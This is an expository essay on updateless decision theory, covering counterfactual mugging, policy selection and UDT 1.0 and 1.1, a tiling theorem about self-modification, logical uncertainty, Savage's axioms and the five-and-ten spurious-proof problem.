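# Empirical and Logical Updatelessness: Can One Half of Updateless Decision Theory Stand Without the Other?

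## Priors, policies and the decision not to update

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent follows the complete plan that looked best before it had learned anything, even when something it has since learned makes the next step look like a waste of money. Wei Dai (2009) proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. An agent can learn by observation, as when it looks to see how a coin fell, or by computation, as when it works out whether a distant digit of pi is even. Researchers have a fairly good account of how an agent can set aside what it has observed when choosing, but no equally good account for what it has computed. It is therefore an open question whether the part of the theory that deals with observation can work without the part that deals with computation.

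The vocabulary comes from Bayesian epistemology, the study of how strongly a person ought to believe things. A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1. An agent's prior is the set of credences it has before any observation. When evidence arrives, the agent updates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes in two steps. The agent sets its credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. For example, suppose an agent has a credence of 1/6 in each face of a fair die. If someone reports that the result is even, its credence in each odd face falls to zero and its credence in each even face rises to 1/3. In general, the new credence in X after evidence E is the old credence in "X and E" divided by the old credence in E.

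To choose an act, an agent needs values as well as credences. It assigns each outcome a number, called a utility, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome given the act, and adds up the results to get the act's expected utility. The basic slogan of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. (In the examples below, utility is simply dollars.) People disagree about what "given the act" means. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Evidential decision theory counts whatever the act is a sign of, whether or not the act causes it. For the question of updating, this disagreement matters less than the fact that both theories are normally updateful, meaning that the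 agent first updates on everything it has seen and then uses the resulting credences to pick an act.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case against choosing that way is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. After the toss, Omega explains all this to the agent and says that the coin came up tails.

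| Plan | If heads | If tails | Worth before the toss | Worth after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The prior assigns each side of the coin a probability of one half, so the plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateful agent that has seen tails assigns heads a probability of zero, so it sees only a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, and keeps its money.

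Nesov tried to rule out easy ways around the problem. A postscript specifies that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so the agent can't assume that another version of it is collecting the $10,000. Omega also never comes back, so the agent can't gain a reputation by paying. Nesov ends the post by asking whether giving up the money is an example of winning, and doesn't answer. The idea was not entirely new, since a commenter pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case by Korff in 2007.

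Another commenter, Caspian, objected by inventing a rival predictor, No-mega, who pays $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Then the paying plan is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the refusing plan $10,000 × p, so paying is better as long as p is below about 0.33. The principle of choosing by the prior survives this objection, but an updateless agent is only as good as its prior, since the right plan depends on the probability it assigned to each predictor before meeting either.

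The story does not need an infallible being. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game that they consider equivalent. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. Suppose she draws a low card. Showing it costs her nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, so if she shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she would have lost a full dollar on the other draw. Showing low cards therefore loses 50 cents on average, while always hiding the card keeps Bob at one half and loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw, Alice would want to commit to hiding her card, even though with a low card in her hand this means giving up 25 cents for the sake of a draw that never happened.

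The $4,950 in Nesov's case, like the 25 cents in Alice's, is the value of a whole plan. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call a map from observations to actions a policy, and they argue that agents should choose among policies. They point out that an agent that does so can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but the reverse is not always possible. Where the two methods differ, the agent that chooses a policy does better as judged by the prior. Someone who already knows the coin landed tails can object that judging by the prior assumes the answer.

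Choosing between policies instead of acts is not enough to make an agent pay. An agent that has seen tails could score the policies "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails" with its updated credences, and it would again get −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. More generally, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) says that to act as it would have committed itself to act, an agent must both choose a decision rule and stop conditioning on its observations. The paper therefore prefers the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

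### Binding and reflective consistency

Suppose an updateful agent hears about the game the day before the toss. Its credences are still even, so it calculates that a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. But it also knows that it will refuse to pay tomorrow if the coin lands tails. Omega knows this too, so the agent's expected gain is zero. Nesov mentions a remedy, a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it fails to pay Omega. If the coin then lands tails, the agent must choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so even an updateful agent pays Omega and never incurs the penalty. The agent should be willing to spend up to $4,950 to get such a contract.

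In the mugging itself, the agent cannot commit in advance, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. How late an agent would still commit depends on its decision theory, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*. If Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a copy, a causal agent will bind itself only before the scan, since nothing it does afterwards can change the copy. An evidential agent will still bind itself after the scan, provided it hasn't seen the coin, because it treats its own choice as a strong sign of the copy's choice. The usual set-up assumes this correlation, but an evidential agent need not believe in it. Both agents refuse to pay after seeing tails, though an agent that thinks it might be the copy inside Omega's simulation can have ordinary reasons to pay.

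An agent is reflectively consistent if, by its own standards, it has no reason to replace its way of deciding with a different one. An agent that would pay to restrict its own future choices lacks this consistency, and would also alter its own workings if it could. The updateful agent in the mugging is an example. The updateless agent already does what its earlier self would have committed to, so a contract would add nothing. Much of the forum's interest in the matter came from artificial intelligence, where a program might be able to rewrite itself.

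The repair is open to both causal and evidential theorists. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that every updateful theory has an updateless version, in which the agent makes the choices its past self would have agreed to commit to. The same paper warns against expecting too much, using the example of an Omega that destroys any agent it catches using decision theory X. Users of X have no good policy in that case, whatever X is, so it would be odd to hold the failure against X in particular. Reflective consistency is a reasonable requirement over some class of problems, but no decision theory satisfies it over all of them.

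Philosophers dispute whether the wish to be bound is a fault. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads agents who face sequences of choices to disaster only when they can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham applied that claim to other debates in decision theory, found that it had surprising implications there, and concluded that philosophers should reject it. If the claim holds, the mugging shows only that contracts are useful, but if it fails, a defender of updating needs another reason to excuse the refusal. The obvious reason is that the gamble worth $4,950 is over and the agent lost it. The mugging doesn't refute someone who sincerely says this, but it does show that they would have paid, a day earlier, to become someone who wouldn't refuse.

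### Dai's proposal

Dai's proposal came some months after Nesov's post and used the mugging as its first worked example. The agent is a program that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and must return an output. It has a list of other programs, each describing a way the world might be, and each with a fixed weight. For every output it could return on this input, the agent works out how those programs would run, and it returns the output with the best weighted result.

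This agent never rules out a world because the input contradicts it. Worlds whose outcomes don't depend on the present choice add the same amount to the value of every option, so the agent can ignore them without setting their probability to zero. It therefore often behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian. In another of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colours of balls as they come out of an urn, and makes the same predictions that updating would give.

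The two methods give different answers in the mugging. Dai swaps the sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for money on heads, and starts the agent off with $100. If the agent pays, it ends with $0 in the heads world and $10,100 in the tails world, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, as before.

The calculation works only if the agent judges that Omega's prediction will match its own output, which is a judgement about what a computation would return. When Dai first proposed the theory, he assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would make such judgements, but he left its contents blank because nobody is logically omniscient and how to handle mathematical uncertainty was an open problem.

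### Two kinds of ignorance

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a question that mathematics settles, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. A fair coin could have landed the other way, but the digit could not have been different, and a person who doesn't know whether it is even lacks only computation. Such uncertainty is common. Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) describes chess players who know where each piece can move but miss the checkmate because they haven't put that information together.

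Standard Bayesian theory does not allow for such people. Credences over all the possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a statement is the total for the possibilities in which it is true. A logical truth is true in all of them, so its credence has to be 1, as the *Bayesian Epistemology* entry points out. The parity of a digit of pi follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so an agent certain of the axioms must be certain of the parity before computing anything. This requirement is called logical omniscience. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* took up a complaint by Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

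Coin-tossing examples hide the problem with assuming logical omniscience. Pettigrew (2020) observes in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* that omniscience requires only trivialities in such an example, such as being sure that a coin which didn't land heads landed tails. His counterexample is a first-year logic student filling in the truth table for Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The student isn't irrational to start out less than certain of the law and gain confidence with each row.

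The requirement is hard to give up because the main arguments for Bayesian credences appear to support it. According to the Dutch book argument, for example, credences are irrational if they commit an agent to bets it is bound to lose. Somebody with a credence of one half that a certain digit is even should be happy to pay $49 for a ticket that returns $100 if it is. If the digit is in fact odd, the ticket pays out in no logically possible world, so the purchase is a guaranteed loss. Pettigrew, building on Hacking, answers that the relevant worlds are those this person hasn't yet ruled out by experience or reasoning. The ticket pays out in some of those worlds, so buying it doesn't show irrationality.

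A Bayesian can allow for logical ignorance, but this has drawbacks. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If an agent starts with a prior over mathematics and conditions on each thing it proves, its beliefs tend to swing back and forth without settling, unless its designer restricts the domain and chooses the prior carefully.

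An updateless agent can disregard how the coin fell by going back to a prior that gives each side a probability of one half, and the standard theory includes such a prior. To disregard the result of a computation, the agent would need a prior on which the digit was as likely to be odd as even. The standard theory has no such prior, because the credence that the digit is odd was 0 or 1 from the start. Nesov nevertheless posed the mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), only months after the original. Ten years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical updatelessness among the major open problems of decision theory.

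Empirical updatelessness concerns observed facts that could have been otherwise, while logical updatelessness concerns the results of reasoning and computation. One appealing option is to keep only empirical updatelessness. The agent would compute whatever it could, believe the results and act on them, and it would return to its prior only for what it had observed. Can an agent be updateless about observations alone? And is logical updatelessness really the fragile half, or does empirical updatelessness already depend on it, as the unspecified part of Dai's proposal might suggest?

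## Updatelessness about observations, worked in full

An agent that is updateless about observations needs a set O of observations it might make, a set Aₒ of actions available after each observation o, a prior p, a utility function u, and a way to find the policy that scores best by p. This formalism comes from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), where A is the set of actions, Eₚ is the expected value under p, and Π is the set of all policies. A policy π picks one action from Aₒ for every o, and π* is the policy the agent actually follows. Whatever the agent remembers counts as part of its observation, so a change in its memory is a change in o.

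Their version of counterfactual mugging has smaller stakes than Nesov's, and heads is the losing side. Omega asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it pays $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10. The agent has a choice only on heads, so Π contains just two policies, paying and refusing. Paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and refusing has an expected value of $0.

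### Two formulas

An updateful agent of the evidential kind, having seen o, chooses the action a in Aₒ with the highest value of

Eₚ(u | π*(o) = a, o)

The bar means "given", so this is the expected utility given both that the agent does a and that it has seen o. Dai's first version of the theory, which people now call UDT 1.0, drops the second condition:

π*(o) = argmax over a in Aₒ of Eₚ(u | π*(o) = a)

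"Argmax" means the option that maximizes the quantity after it. The observation appears in the formula only inside the supposition "on seeing o, I do a", and the agent never treats it as a fact about which world it is in. When Omega asks for the $10, the agent therefore compares an expected $45 from paying with $0 from refusing, and pays.

In 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses its entire policy together. This is UDT 1.1:

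π* = argmax over π in Π of Eₚ(u | π* = π)

The agent then does whatever π* prescribes for the observation it has made.

π* appears on both sides of each formula, but Demski and colleagues note that a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code, avoids this apparent circularity. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), a pedantic restatement of Dai's two versions, shows a bigger gap. It lists everything a programmer would have to supply, including the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left blank. For UDT 1.0, this is a function that takes an input, an output and a possible history of the world, and returns the probability of that history if the agent were to answer that input with that output. For UDT 1.1, it takes a whole policy instead of the input and output. In the newer formalism the prior p serves this purpose, since it has to yield an expected utility for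 every supposition of the form "my policy is π". (What such a supposition means to an agent that knows its own code is a separate difficulty.) Neither formalism includes a method for arriving at these numbers. For the mugging we can get them from the story, because we know that Omega predicts correctly.

### Why the whole policy

Demski and colleagues illustrate the flaw in UDT 1.0 with two buttons. An experimenter asks the agent to press red or green, then erases its memory of the press, tells it this is the second try, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

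Suppose that the agent is on its second try, has a credence of q that it pressed red on the first, and doesn't change that credence based on what it chooses now. Then pressing red is worth $5 × q and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − q), so red is better whenever q is above 2/3. At q = 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1. On the first try, the agent reasons the same way about the second. An agent that starts out confident that it is the sort to press red will therefore press red twice, collect $5, and find its prior confirmed.

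UDT 1.1 avoids this problem. The agent scores four policies and chooses green-green, which is worth $10, over red-red, which is worth $5, and the two mixed policies, which are worth nothing. Its prior about its own habits makes no difference, because supposing a policy fixes what it does on both tries. UDT 1.0 would also have pressed green both times if the two tries had looked exactly alike, because there would have been only one observation, and one choice of action would have covered both presses.

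A better sense of how its choices go together would not be enough to fix UDT 1.0. The agent would have pressed green if it had regarded each press as a sure sign of the other, but this approach fails in Dai's own example. Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose option A or option B. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise they get nothing. If copy 1 takes its choice as a sign that copy 2 will choose the same, both options are worth $0. If it takes its choice as a sign that copy 2 will choose the opposite, both options are worth $10, so it may as well choose A, but copy 2 can reason the same way and choose A as well. A UDT 1.1 agent scores the four policies, finds two that are worth $10, and settles on one of them, say "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2". Both copies run the same search and break the tie in the same way, so they get paid.

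The two choices can even occur in different worlds. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. This person also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT 1.0 agent that is more than two-thirds sure its counterpart would take the $10 will take the $10 too, whereas a UDT 1.1 agent always gets $20.

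### A first tiling theorem

For a long time, it was plausible but unproven that updateless agents do not prefer to modify themselves. A proof that a kind of agent has this property is called a tiling result, because the agent's way of deciding repeats from one moment to the next, like tiles across a floor. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski knew of no tiling theorem for updateless decision theory and called its reflective consistency a conjecture. One commenter thought the conjecture was probably false and argued that an updateless evidential agent would prefer a successor that decides differently.

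*Understanding Trust* supplied a theorem the next year. It marks some actions as self-modifying. Each of these overwrites a fixed list of entries in the agent's policy, and each has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. If the action is a robot rewiring its own circuits with a soldering iron, the double is the robot convincingly pretending to do so. Any policy π can be turned into an effective policy, eff(π), by replacing every self-modifying action with its double, writing the overwritten entries directly into the policy, and repeating until no self-modification is left. The effective policy has the same outward behaviour as π, but the agent never modifies itself.

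For example, the agent in the mugging might hear about the game the day before, when it can either wait or rewire itself so that it will pay.

| What the policy prescribes | Effective policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then refuse | Wait, then refuse | $0 |
| Wait, then pay | Wait, then pay | $45 |
| Rewire, then refuse (overwritten with "pay") | Pretend to rewire, then pay | $45 |

An updateful agent strictly prefers to rewire, for the same reason it would buy a binding contract. The UDT 1.1 agent can choose "wait, then pay" directly, so it gains nothing by rewiring.

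The theorem needs one assumption, that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Demski and colleagues call this Policy Fairness. It means that an environment may reward or punish an agent for what it does, but not for how it thinks. For example, it is fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could have walked another way, but unfair to punish it for running on one kind of processor instead of another. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, since an environment could otherwise punish every agent that declines to modify itself. The Omega from the previous section that destroys all users of decision theory X violates the assumption, while the Omega of the mugging satisfies it.

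The theorem is that, under Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. To prove this, let πₘ be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy, eff(πₘ), contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(πₘ)) = eff(πₘ). The policies πₘ and eff(πₘ) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. So no self-modifying policy can be better than every policy without self-modification. The agent may still be indifferent between them, so the theorem doesn't rule out rewiring in the example above, but it does rule out a strict preference for it.

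In this formalism, self-modification must work with certainty and can't depend on the current policy. Whoever sets up the problem must also choose the actions so that the swapping process ends in exactly one effective policy, which excludes modifications that undo each other in an endless loop.

Demski and colleagues themselves find the result "not very satisfying", for a different reason. The agent chooses its whole policy in one maximisation, so an earlier self never has to trust a later one. In McAllister's version, the UDT 1.1 agent does a calculation that depends on no input, and if it remembers the answer, it can look up what to do from then on without working out another expected utility. No agent could do this in a complicated world, where even forty separate yes-or-no decisions allow about a trillion policies. A real agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises. Yudkowsky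 and Herreshoff had earlier proposed the Vingean Principle, that a tiling result should allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self will do. The theorem for UDT 1.1 doesn't meet that standard. UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it leaves each choice until the observation comes, and Demski and colleagues go on to prove tiling theorems for it under stronger assumptions.

The proof is short because the agent has, in effect, done all its thinking before it sees anything. That is fine for an agent with unlimited computing power and a fixed list of possible observations. The result is what one would want from the empirical half of the theory, but it doesn't cover an agent that learns by computing.

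### The mugging with demonstration flips

An updateless agent can still use evidence, as Demski and colleagues show with a mugging in which the coin may be biased. Every bias is equally likely at the start. Before the official flip, Omega flips the coin several times in front of the agent, so that the agent can estimate how often it lands heads. The official flip has the same $10 and $100 at stake. What the agent should do depends on how Omega decides whether to pay on tails.

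In Version A, Omega considers what the agent would have done after seeing the demonstration flips it actually saw. Let h be the estimated chance of heads after those flips. Paying is worth (1 − h) × $100 − h × $10, or $100 − $110h. This is positive when h is below 10/11, so the agent should pay below that value and refuse above it.

When every bias is equally likely beforehand, an agent that has seen k heads in n flips should estimate the chance of heads at (k + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that goes back to Laplace. The agent needs a long run of heads before it refuses:

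| Demonstration flips | Estimated chance of heads | Worth of paying in Version A | Choice in Version A | Choice in Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | $45.00 | Pay | Pay |
| 8 heads out of 8 | 9/10 | $1.00 | Pay | Pay |
| 9 heads out of 9 | 10/11 | $0.00 | Either | Pay |
| 10 heads out of 10 | 11/12 | −$0.83 | Refuse | Pay |

The agent learns from the demonstration flips as a Bayesian would. When Omega asks for the $10, the agent also knows that the official flip came up heads, but it leaves that result out of h. An updateful agent would use that result too, and would refuse to pay in every row.

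In Version B, Omega pays the $100 on tails with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of giving up the $10 across all the demonstration flips it might have seen. Suppose there are ten demonstration flips and the agent considers a policy of refusing after ten heads. When the official flip lands heads, there is a 1/6 chance that ten heads came before it. Refusing therefore lowers Omega's probability of paying on tails by 1/6, which costs the agent 1/2 × 1/6 × $100, or $8.33. It saves the agent $10 with a probability of 1/12, or $0.83. So the agent should pay even after ten heads, and the same calculation favours paying after any other sequence. The agent treats the official flip as if the coin were fair, because the average of all the possible biases is fair.

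This calculation weights each sequence of flips by its probability given an official heads, so the evidence doesn't affect the decision, whatever the stakes. If Omega used the prior probability of each sequence instead, the agent would still always pay $10 for the chance of $100. But if the price were $60, it would refuse whenever h was above 5/6. So even in Version B, the evidence is irrelevant only because of how Omega weights the cases.

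Demski and colleagues conclude that the agent behaves updatefully about a piece of information exactly when Omega uses that information in reasoning about what the agent would have done.

### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

The same lesson holds without Omega, and a standard identity of probability theory shows why. Let φ be a supposition about the agent's policy, such as "on seeing o₁, I do a". Its expected utility is a weighted sum over everything the agent might observe:

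Eₚ(u | φ) = sum over all o of p(o | φ) × Eₚ(u | φ, o)

Each term is the probability of one branch multiplied by its expected utility. Suppose that what the agent does on seeing o₁ doesn't affect what it gets in any other branch or how likely any branch is. Then the other terms stay the same whichever action it chooses, so the best action is the one that maximises Eₚ(u | φ, o₁), which is also what an updateful agent maximises. The updateless agent doesn't raise this branch's probability to 1, but that doesn't affect its choice, because the probability multiplies the expected utility of every action equally.

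Dai's urn, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, makes a good test. It holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came out. Consider the entry in its policy for the case where the first ball was red. That case has a prior probability of 1/2 and leaves four red and five white balls, so a prediction of r contributes

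1/2 × [4/9 × log r + 5/9 × log(1 − r)]

to the expected score. The maximum is at r = 4/9, the proportion of red balls left, and the 1/2 in front doesn't move it. An updateful agent would give the same answer. In a sample run that Dai printed, the first two balls were red and the predictions went from 1/2 to 4/9 to 3/8.

The agent departs from updating when its choice affects the expected utility of another branch, as in the mugging, or the probabilities of the branches. The wiki entry gives an example of the second kind, in which Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose a theft costs her $50 and carrying out the threat costs her another $200, and Bob would steal with probability 0.1 if she is the type to carry it out and 0.9 if she isn't. Her expected loss is 0.1 × $250 = $25 if she is the type who retaliates and 0.9 × $50 = $45 if she isn't, so retaliation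 is the better policy by her prior. Once Bob has stolen, an updateful Alice weighs only the extra $200 and does nothing, and if Bob can tell this in advance, he is likely to steal.

*Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) discusses an extreme case, in which an agent's choice can make its own observation impossible. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent sees two boxes, a small one with some money in it and a large one that is empty. Omega would have filled the large box for an agent that leaves the small one on seeing the large one empty. An updateful agent takes the small box, since some money is better than none. Demski's updateless agent would leave it, because agents with that policy find the large box full. A reader objected that Omega should instead predict what the agent does on seeing a *full* large box, in which case an agent that sees an empty one should take the small box. Both can be right,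 since they are describing different Omegas. With the reader's Omega, the choice on seeing an empty box affects no other branch, so the updateless agent takes the money too.

An updateless agent therefore has to know what its choice affects in worlds it no longer believes in. In problems about coins, urns and thieves, the problem's description usually determines this.

### Policies as acts in Savage's theorem

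The argument so far assumes that the agent should rank policies by expected utility. Leonard Savage's theorem, from the 1950s, is the best-known attempt to derive expected utility from more basic assumptions. As Schwarz explains in *Overlapping acts*, Savage treats an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. If a person's preferences among such acts obey certain axioms, there are probabilities for the states and utilities for the outcomes such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

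A commenter on Demski's forum post *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued that choosing among policies follows naturally from this theorem. Savage used the word "act", but the theorem holds for anything that links what we don't control to what we care about, as a policy does. In the mugging, the policy of paying links heads to −$10 and tails to +$100, while the policy of refusing links both to $0. So a rational agent, in Savage's sense, will behave as if it were choosing the policy with the highest expected utility.

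The commenter's example was the absent-minded driver, who must pass two intersections that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. In the usual version, turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Suppose we treat the intersections as the states and the choice at each one as the act. Always going straight (worth 1) is better than always turning (worth 0). But if both plans are changed so that the driver goes straight at the first intersection, the plan that turns at the second is worth 4 and the plan that goes straight is still worth 1. This reversal violates one of Savage's axioms, which says that which act is better should not depend on what happens in states where the two acts agree. If the driver instead chooses one plan for the whole road, the intersections are no longer separate states, and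 the conflict with the axiom disappears.

The example is strong but needs an addition. The driver's best plan is to go straight with probability 2/3 at each intersection, which is worth 4/3 on average. A randomized plan does not link a given road to a single outcome, so it isn't yet an act in Savage's sense. We can add dice to the description of the world and let the plan depend on how they fall. But Savage's theorem implies only that the driver has some probability for each face, so setting that probability at one-sixth needs a separate justification.

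As an argument for updatelessness, it has a larger problem, because the axioms govern the agent's preferences at one time but don't specify which time. An agent that has seen the coin land heads can rank the same two policies while assigning tails a probability of zero. It then prefers to refuse, and it still obeys every axiom. Savage's theorem gives the agent a set of probabilities both before and after it sees the coin, and provides no reason to prefer either set. The theorem supports only choosing policies rather than single steps.

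Another commenter in the same discussion filled the gap by appealing to reflective consistency, arguing that a theory isn't worth studying if agents would abandon it at the first chance. That may be a good argument, but Savage's axioms add little to it.

In *Coherent Care*, Demski takes another route and rejects some philosophers' view that updateful and updateless theories are compatible because they answer different questions, "which action is best?" and "which policy is best?" respectively. Demski proposes instead to judge a way of deciding by how well it does on average over the whole problem, including every situation that might arise. The agent's beliefs must match how often things happen in the problem, or the test would be unfair. By this standard, the updateless agent does best in each such problem. Someone who has already seen the coin land can object to this average too. Demski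 also concedes that the updateless agent has a real disadvantage, because it must bring a prior of its own, while an updateful agent can decide from its present beliefs alone.

Savage also needs the states to be outside the agent's control, and "Bob steals" is not, since Alice's policy affects it. We can repair this by taking Bob's character as the state, meaning whether he steals from everyone, from no one, only from people who let it go, or, less plausibly, only from people who retaliate. Each of Alice's policies then leads to a definite outcome for each kind of Bob. But we have constructed these states from the ways Bob might respond to each policy. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that the axioms are more compelling for states that the problem supplies naturally than for states that an analyst has constructed. On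 their view, the argument from Savage is weaker for Alice than for someone betting on a coin.

The mugging falls in between. The coin is a natural state that the agent doesn't control, but the outcome "+$100 on tails" also depends on Omega's prediction, which varies with the policy. We had to assume that Omega would predict payment from an agent that pays in order to write down that outcome. Savage's theorem takes the outcomes of each policy as given. If Omega is a program and the agent can read its code, the agent has to compute what Omega predicts for each policy before it can compare policies.

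## Does scoring a policy already require logical counterfactuals?

To compare policies, an agent has to work out what would happen if it followed each of them, although it will follow only one. If the agent is a program that knows its own code, which policy it follows is a mathematical fact, as fixed as a digit of pi. Supposing that it follows a different policy means supposing something mathematically false, and a claim about what would happen in that case is a logical counterfactual. So empirical updatelessness may already need a theory of logical counterfactuals, which logical updatelessness also needs and still lacks.

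The theory's origins give some support to this suspicion. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls policy selection the first of two ideas behind updateless decision theory. The second, as Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, is that an agent should consider changing the logical output of its algorithm, not just its hardware's physical behavior. They credit Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky with finding this idea independently, and knew of no formal method of evaluating such counterfactuals that suited decision theory.

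An agent can use logical counterfactuals for two purposes. It can ask what would happen if its own algorithm chose otherwise, which any agent that can work out its own behaviour may have to ask, whether or not it updates. It can also ask what would happen if a mathematical fact unrelated to its code, such as a digit of pi, were different. Only an agent that wants to be updateless about mathematics needs to answer this second question. *Embedded Agency* lists logical counterfactuals about an agent's own actions and logical updatelessness as separate open problems. If scoring a policy requires answering only the first question, or neither, an agent could be empirically updateless without being logically updateless.

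### Five dollars or ten

A video game player can treat the game as a function from button presses to results. *Embedded Agency* contrasts this player with an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent's choice is a fact about that world, and the agent is not given a function from choices to results.

The five-and-ten problem shows how badly this can fail. An agent that cares only about money must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever bill the agent picks. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

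Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find it.
2. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent then takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
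5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own system of logic can prove this, because the argument relies only on the two programs.
6. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

Researchers call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid and P is true, but P is true only because the agent takes the $5. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

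This agent treats the two bills differently, because it takes the $10 by default. We could instead have it search through proofs, shorter ones first, and act on the first one that shows what taking each bill leads to. It then takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If we rewrite the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the genuine proof gets longer and the agent finds a spurious one first.

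A little uncertainty often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Or suppose an agent nearly always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to turn out badly, because agents with damaged circuits tend to do badly. If that is its only reason for going left, its reasoning is faulty.

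The five-and-ten problem does not depend on updatelessness. The agent makes no observation, so a policy is a single action, and an updateful agent would do the same calculation and fail in the same way. The agent also never has to imagine that a digit of pi is different. The problem therefore shows that an agent that can predict itself needs a way to reason about the choices it won't make, but this is not an objection to empirical updatelessness in particular.

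### Conditioning on a policy while unsure of it

A similar problem arises with probabilities. Conditioning on an action means dividing by its probability, so if the agent is certain that it won't take the action, the result is 0/0, which is undefined. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code assigns a probability of 1 to the policy it will follow and 0 to every other, so the UDT 1.1 formula scores only that policy. *Embedded Agency* points out that giving up omniscience doesn't remove the problem, because a more realistic agent may also be able to work out what it will do.

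The agent can avoid 0/0 by staying unsure of its own choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and applies it to the twin prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, so it can cooperate without a logical counterfactual. The theory guarantees that the agent's predictions will become accurate if the true universe is among its initial hypotheses. However, these agents update on what they see, so they don't score whole policies from their priors.

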